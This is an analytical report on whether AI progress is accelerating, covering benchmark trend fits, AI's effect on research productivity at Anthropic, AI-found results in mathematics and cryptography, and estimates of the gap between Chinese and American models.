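In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the recent acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures. These were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes, one built from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data closely but predicts badly.

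The straight line predicted less accurately than a pair of lines on every measure except WeirdML. The pair was the best predictor on the other three, with one line for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is evidence that the pace changed but doesn't show by how much.

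On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted to all the models gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies have not recently trained them for. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a modest change in the trend could have gone unnoticed.

WeirdML may be a warning about the other three measures. They consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That is the kind of task that suits reinforcement learning, in which a company lets a model try a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Companies have put much more effort into this kind of training since 2024, so some of the acceleration is probably confined to work that machines can mark. (Such work includes writing software and finding flaws in it,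 which matter a good deal to states.)

### Reading a slope on an artificial scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI progress is speeding up, or by how much, because no measure of AI has equal units. A thermometer has equal units, so a rise of 10 degrees means the same amount of warming anywhere on its scale.

The measured acceleration in the time horizon depends heavily on the unit. The time horizon grew by 36 minutes in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and by 9 hours in the 6 months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Progress became about 50 times faster measured in hours, but about twice as fast measured in doublings. The rate of progress could even have stayed constant, if a doubling gets easier as tasks get longer. This is plausible because a 12-hour programming task may be mostly a string of shorter ones, and a model that rarely makes mistakes it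 can't correct could do 24 hours of such work almost as easily as 12.

The ECI's measure of ability depends on which benchmarks exist, although its units look more objective because one unit always changes the odds of a right answer by the same factor. If half the benchmarks test competition mathematics and companies start training hard for it, the index rises faster even if models get no better at anything else.

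Lewis's objection is right about the size of the acceleration, but it doesn't rule out an acceleration. The order of the models and the date on which one overtakes another don't depend on the units. Three measures with different units also show faster progress from about the same time, when companies began to train models in a new way. That would be an odd coincidence if the acceleration came only from how one of the scales was constructed.

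### Progress per unit of effort

Research productivity in AI depends on how fast research effort grew. The chip figures showed that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 ten months later. Revenue, which pays for part of the research, grew even faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the leading companies' combined revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026.

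Suppose research effort doubled every year, like the cost of the hardware. The ECI's slow period and its fast one each cover about two years, so the middle of one is two years after the middle of the other, and effort quadrupled in between. Progress rose from 8 points a year to 15. Research productivity therefore changed by a factor of

**(15 / 8) / 4 ≈ 0.47,**

which means that it halved in about two years. In chips, halving took about ten. Productivity would have risen only if effort had grown by less than 37 percent a year, and none of the figures for staff, hardware or money is that low. By this reckoning AI resembles the fields that Bloom and his colleagues studied, except that effort has grown so quickly that progress sped up anyway. The result inherits the ECI's trouble with units, and anyone who measured progress in hours of task length would find that productivity had soared.

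Computing power is a more natural unit, since researchers can ask how much of it a company needs to reach a fixed level of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), the paper behind the ECI's method, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut this amount to about a sixth each year.

Recent disclosures suggest that algorithms now matter more than the size of the training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. These runs were therefore less than five times the size of GPT-4's, while algorithmic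 gains of sixfold a year would compound to 216-fold over the same three years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold every year, and at that pace a 2026 model would have used more than 10²⁷ operations.

Kaplan adds that outside estimates of Anthropic's computing power have usually been too high. Estimates of algorithmic gains rely on such figures, so if the errors have grown over time, the true gain is more than sixfold. But even when training runs are small, research takes a lot of computing power, because companies test new algorithms in thousands of experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The supply of chips therefore remains a better guide to research effort than the size of one training run.

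### A measure with a different history

In November 2026 OpenAI published a third measure of pace, which shows almost no progress for much of the period when the ECI was speeding up. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct word or fragment a probability of about 37 percent on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.80 means about 45 percent.

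OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored nearly the same as GPT-4. The loss then fell steeply in 2026. Someone who judged AI by this curve alone would have concluded at the end of 2025 that it had stagnated. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a flaw in the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test text is small.)

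Kaplan's reply sets the losses beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, since the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but was still weaker than o1. The acceleration since 2024 therefore began with a change in how companies used their pretrained models, and pretraining didn't start improving quickly again until 2026. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. A company can easily increase a small budget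 tenfold, but not one that is already half of its total spending.

### Eight times as much code

Most of AI's effect on AI research so far comes through programming, and the companies' own evidence about its size has been weak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In a review that May, METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It added that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in the report.

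Anthropic later published figures that don't depend on opinion. In one of its internal tests, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as engineers had in 2021–24, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

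Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who was giving his own opinion, worked out how much research eight times as much code might yield. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and used a standard formula from economics:

**research work = code^0.5 × everything else^0.5**

"Everything else" includes choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, research work rises by √8, or about 2.83 times. Progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments. Kwa takes a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, which gives researchers' work an exponent of 0.55 and computing power one of 0.45. If AI does nothing to increase computing power, the overall speed-up is

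**2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77.**

Eight times as much code would therefore make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times as much research work, or about 12 times as much code.

In the formula, researchers can make up for a shortage of coding or thinking with more of the other. If they couldn't, and every experiment needed fixed amounts of code and thought, code that took no time to write would at most double their output, because they could spend all of their time thinking instead of half. They would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much, so either extra code can partly make up for limited thinking time or much of the new code is of little use.

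The second possibility is the main weakness of Kwa's estimate. In an early-2025 METR trial, programmers who were allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks, although that estimate is very uncertain. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code, and the same arithmetic would give a speed-up of only 1.3.

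### METR's months at Anthropic

Better evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had studied Anthropic's internal data on models, code, computing power and headcount for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, it got 1.4. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely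 to benchmarks.

Much of the acceleration appears only in models that the public can't use. Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026, scored about one point above Anthropic's previous trend, which is within the margin of error. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published because METR included unreleased models. The evidence for acceleration is therefore weaker in the public record than in the private one.

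Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied it by 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7. That is close to Kwa's figure, but the agreement means little because both calculations rest on guesses.

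METR gave little weight to the employees' own estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the strongest internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. If that were true of all research work, Greenblatt's rule would give an overall speed-up of 3.9 times, well above anything METR measured. Such estimates have been badly wrong before. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

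The larger difficulty is that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence is open to several interpretations.

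Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to look fast, but METR concluded that the company's public report understated how much AI was accelerating its research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a figure in the private version of the same report implied a speed-up of 1.97 by METR's calculation (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

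OpenAI, by contrast, credits its own steep gains of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The two companies' gains may really have different causes, or the companies may be counting differently, since an engineer who uses AI to carry out a plan from 2024 can credit either the plan or the AI. No outsider has done a comparable study of OpenAI.

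The effect could grow, because a model that speeds up research helps produce a better model, which speeds up research further. At Anthropic, people still direct the work and AI mostly assists them. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of these limits several times during the study and isn't confident in the conclusion. Greenblatt's rule suggests that computing power will be the hardest limit to overcome. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have to do about 66 times as much work to make progress ten times as fast.

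## Mathematics and code-breaking done with AI

A state gains little from AI if it speeds up only AI development. Cryptography, the science of codes, gives the clearest evidence that AI also speeds up research in another field states care about. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled mathematical problems that had stood for decades and found weaknesses in codes that experts had studied for years. But no published result lets anyone read messages protected by up-to-date encryption, and the discoveries that most alarmed governments remain secret.

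### Hard problems that protect secrets

Two strangers can exchange secrets over the internet because some calculations are easy to do and very hard to undo. RSA, a system from 1977, relies on multiplication. A computer can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233 faster than it can factor 3,233, and the difference grows enormously with the size of the numbers. Anyone who knows the product can encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the factors can decrypt it. A typical RSA key today is a 2,048-bit number with 617 digits. Metz writes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that breaking one would take many trillions of years.

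In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly find the factors of large numbers. Nobody has built one big enough, but a spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. Cryptographers therefore looked for problems that would be hard for quantum computers too. They favour problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

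Lattice codes hide a secret behind small errors. Suppose the secret is x = 4 and y = 7, and sums wrap around as on a 17-hour clock, so 47 becomes 13. The owner publishes two sums, each off by one: 3x + 5y ≈ 14 (the true value is 13) and 6x + 2y ≈ 3 (the true value is 4). An outsider who solves them as exact equations gets y = 1 instead of 7, because combining the equations also combines their errors. A sender can hide a yes or a no by adding 8, about half of 17, to such a sum or leaving it unchanged, and only someone who knows x and y can tell which.

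With two unknowns, a computer can try every pair. ML-KEM, a lattice system for agreeing on secret keys, has at least 512 unknowns and does its arithmetic on a clock with 3,329 hours. To save time and space, it uses coefficients that repeat in a pattern. The smallest version needs 1,024 different coefficients, instead of the 262,144 it would need without the pattern. Cryptographers call such lattices structured and have long worried that the structure might help an attacker. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, nevertheless made ML-KEM a standard in August 2024, along with ML-DSA, which uses structured lattices for digital signatures.

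### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November 2026, all based on results from an internal Claude model. Three support the security of lattice codes. The fourth presents a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly with problem size than expected.

Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier. They and others formed a panel of 21, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to assess such discoveries. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

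**n^(poly(k) × log n)**

*n* is the size of each repeating block, *k* is the number of blocks, and poly(k) grows like some power of *k*. For fixed *k*, the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of *n*. An algorithm with this property can still be useless at the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n^(20 × log₂ n).

| Block size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
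|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps |

The new attack is far better for large blocks and far worse at 256, the size that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The real algorithm has the same problem. The panel found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards, and that older attacks, which are also hopeless, would need far fewer operations than the new one. It called the new attack "galactic", a term computer scientists use for methods that outperform others only on impractically large problems.

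Designers who want more security keep *n* at 256 and increase the number of blocks, *k*. This also protects the standards, because the new algorithm needs exponentially more computation as *k* increases. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), writes that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the algorithm scales with *k*. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

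Anthropic said that the result lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards. NIST (2026) assessed the work and said on 3 December that it remained confident in both standards. These positions are compatible, since NIST was judging the standards as they are and Anthropic was also allowing for future discoveries. The panel advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old codes with far less effort. It also recommends using two unrelated systems together, so an attacker must break both.

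Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, even for a quantum computer, and the panel counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence when people know how thorough it was, so the panel wants AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent.

### Attacks on older and proposed codes

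Google DeepMind announced in early November that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. According to the news site Digg, one lets an attacker get around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk. NIST stopped approving new signatures with keys this short after 2013, so the results matter little for well-maintained websites. They could matter more to an intelligence agency with an archive of foreign traffic from the 2000s, when 1,024-bit keys were common.

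In July Anthropic reported a better attack on HAWK, a signature system that NIST was considering as a standard, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored data. Neither attack affected a system in use. An Anthropic researcher developed the HAWK attack with Claude Mythos Preview, and the company told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing. When such a flaw is found before a system becomes a standard, nobody has to replace anything.

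These results show AI helping with real cryptographic research, but not how much faster the field is moving. Human cryptographers also break proposed systems regularly. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, another candidate for a post-quantum standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A fair measure of the pace would compare the number and importance of such results from year to year, and nobody seems to have made one.

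### Proofs of October and November

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, showing that computers can solve a basic logic problem faster than researchers had assumed since 1999. OpenAI also showed in October that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. This settled a question open since Volker Strassen beat the schoolbook method in 1969.

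The three problems had stood for 167, 27 and 57 years, but age is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and built other results on it, so probably few had spent years trying to refute it. The three are also successes picked from a much longer list of attempts, and P versus NP, the most famous question in the field, is still open. But there are too many results for luck to be a likely explanation. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compiled in October, covers 188 papers by a single unreleased OpenAI model and leaves out much of the company's catalogue.

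Most of this mathematics has no obvious strategic use. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't help anyone factor a number, and many mathematicians had already assumed it. The fastest known methods of multiplying matrices have usually been faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice. The exception so far is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers used within about a month to find slightly faster non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. As Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, a code is not broken just because an assumption about a hard problem has become weaker.

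### Why these fields moved first

In mathematics and code-breaking, a computer can check an answer. If a model proposes two factors of a key, multiplying them shows whether they are right. Mathematicians check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which the computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Reinforcement learning therefore works as well for proofs as for programming, because a company doesn't have to pay experts to check the model's answers.

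Some results are harder to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the system, so anyone can watch it recover a key. Nobody can run an attack that still needs an infeasible amount of computation, even if it needs less than earlier attacks. Lean helps in that case, but an expert often has to confirm that the theorem in Lean means what people think it means. If someone accidentally defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept many worthless proofs about primes. Mathematicians can easily check a statement of the Riemann hypothesis because it takes only a few lines, but a statement of how much computation an attack needs involves many more definitions.

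Laboratory biology differs from mathematics and code-breaking because an experiment takes days or weeks, uses materials and can fail because of unsteady hands. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole set, as did five of the 76 without it.

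So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling in success, and it did not test models released since. It also isn't directly comparable to the mathematics, because the novices were learning known procedures, whereas Claude and OpenAI's models were looking for results that no expert had. The comparison still helps show what a state could do with AI, because it suggests that written advice removes only some of the obstacles to laboratory work.

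Biology's one large success with AI fits the explanation. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of most proteins by 2020 because laboratories had spent half a century determining about 170,000 shapes by experiment, and DeepMind could check its predictions against them. If checkable answers are what matter, AI should next speed up fields with large stores of measurements or accurate simulations, and take longer to help fields that depend on slow experiments. The slower fields may include much of weapons development, where testing a real aircraft or warhead is expensive.

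### A jump in hacking ability

Breaking into computers is another task with a checkable result, because an attack program either gains control of the target or doesn't. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software. The decision was convenient publicity for Anthropic, which gave outsiders a reason to examine its claim about the model.

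In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* assessed the public evidence. It separated finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means writing a program that uses the flaw to take control. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, to a level the earlier trend would have reached about seven months later, around November. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

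For states, exploiting flaws is probably more important than finding them. Security researchers already report far more flaws than anyone uses in attacks, partly because turning a flaw into a working attack takes scarce skill. If AI supplies that skill, attackers can use a flaw sooner after it is published, and defenders have less time to install the fix. The review is better evidence than the mathematical proofs are that AI has changed what a state can do, although a seven-month lead is modest in a field where other companies soon catch up.

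### Secret discoveries and official warnings

Rumours that AI had broken 2,048-bit RSA spread in late November, and Elon Musk repeated one. The lattice papers did not report such a break. Two days later, however, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had made other discoveries, which affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid.

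On 5 December the two companies gave a few more details in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither company has named the affected systems, but both urge a faster move to the new standards. Those standards replace systems like RSA but not ciphers like AES, so the weaknesses are probably in the older methods for exchanging keys and signing.

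The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had by then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that only small teams in close contact with the agency do this work. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies announced no pause but have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had also told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a report cited in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

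The companies' position is therefore closer to the NSA's narrower request than the headlines suggest. The agency also has more than one motive, since a weakness helps it read foreign messages if only it and two American companies know about it, but mostly helps people repair their systems once everybody knows. As with nuclear fission after 1940, secrecy will make the published record understate what researchers can do.

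Governments reacted quickly by their usual standards. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to the new codes. NIST promised earlier dates for retiring the old codes, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, but hasn't yet set any. A White House memo from June requires agencies to change how their most important systems exchange keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign by the end of 2031, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports. Other systems have until 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

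About 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large network company, already uses ML-KEM, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. It usually runs together with an older system, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. A few companies make most browsers and can update them overnight, while a government agency may have thousands of devices with encryption built in by different suppliers. Slow adoption therefore limits security here much more than a lack of new technology does.

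### The case against slowing down

Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. A Turing Award winner at MIT, she holds that codes earn trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption technology, so she would gain from more interest in the subject.)

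The disagreement turns on time. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule, by which secrets are already in danger if

**years they must stay secret + years needed to switch codes > years until an attacker can break the old code.**

Suppose a ministry's diplomatic messages must stay secret for 10 years and it needs 4 years to switch codes. It sends its last message in the old code in 2030, and that message must stay secret until 2040. If an adversary stores the messages and can break the old code by 2035, the ministry has switched too late. A pause in American research would help by delaying the adversary, but only if the adversary would otherwise learn from that research. Continued research helps if it makes the ministry switch sooner, and December's new deadlines suggest that it does.

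In 1974 IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful general way to attack ciphers. IBM kept it secret at the NSA's request, and academic cryptographers did not publish it until about 1990. But very few people outside government worked on ciphers in 1974, and today any laboratory with a strong enough model can search for such attacks. Anthropic's model found the core of its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released one. If two companies can independently reach the same surprising result within weeks, a secret about a widely used code is unlikely to last 15 years, and Goldwasser's argument against relying on one seems right.

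## The race between the United States and China over frontier AI

How much research American companies can hold back depends on how closely Chinese companies follow them. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between one and eight months behind the best American ones, and some analysts put them only 3 percent behind. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests and calculations. Most of the more careful ones are between four and eight months, a short lead for a country with several times China's computing power.

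### Turning test scores into months

The capability gap is normally backward-looking. Analysts take the best Chinese model's score and ask how long ago an American model first reached it. (A forward-looking gap, the time until a Chinese model reaches today's best American score, is a forecast.) On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score has risen about 15 points a year since 2024. If the best Chinese model is 10 points below the best American one, the gap is

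**10 points / 15 points a year × 12 = 8 months.**

How many months Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on both the gap in points and how fast American models improve. At the pace before 2024, about 8 points a year, a 10-point gap would have been a lag of 15 months. At 30 points a year, it would be 4 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink while Chinese models stay just as many points behind.

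Companies release models weeks or months apart, and two models almost never get the same score, so analysts cannot observe exactly when American models passed a given Chinese score. They can measure the gap from the release of the first American model that scored higher, which understates it, or from the last that scored lower, which overstates it. Some instead draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure how many months apart the lines are.

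*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates how far Kimi K3 trailed American models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it third in the world. It scored below Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and above Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, so American models had passed its level 1.2 to 1.6 months before its release.

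| How the gap is measured | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| From the first American model above Kimi K3 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| From the last American model below it | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Between trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

The trend lines give a larger gap because Kimi K3 was unusually good for a Chinese model, and a line averages it with weaker predecessors. But the choice of index affects the estimated gap more than the choice of method. Agent tasks and short programming jobs, which companies train hard for, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI also includes difficult mathematics, where Kimi K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. However, the ECI score was scaling01's own calculation from early results, and its 90 percent interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to about three and a half months of progress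 at 15 points a year.

### Estimates from 2023 to November 2026

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time was American. The average is based on scores through the end of 2025, so it may not hold for late 2026.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, level with GPT-5 of August 2025 (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek published, the model appeared to match American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that are not public, though an American agency could still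 prefer tests that suit American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap widened in CAISI's data but held roughly steady on the Artificial Analysis index.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones, though only at hacking. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimate is still useful for comparing China with America. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older on short tasks. In simulated attacks on a company's network, it matched one nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,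 found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

Across all abilities, Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also gives four months, citing a Mozilla report. Epoch AI's estimate looks low compared with its own scores. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5), which puts it five to eight months behind. The average may count models as level when their scores are too close to tell apart.

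The Chinese model Kimi K3 did much worse on hacking tests than on general tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the strongest American models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In the same month, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a popular coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

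Other estimates measure the gap by performance. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 3 percent in October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But a month later the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47 (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*).

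| Date | Source | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–25 | Epoch AI | Best models of each country, ECI | 7 months on average |
| March 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | Best models of each country | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American trend | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models | 1–6 months |
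| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the best American model, one benchmark | 3% |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Best models of each country | 65 against 47 points |

### How 3 percent can be eight months

A percentage gap between two models' scores is hard to convert into time without knowing how fast scores rise. On LiveBench, the benchmark Bloomberg Intelligence used, the Chinese model scored 81.1 and the American one 83.4. If the best score there rises by 4 points a year, the 2.3-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

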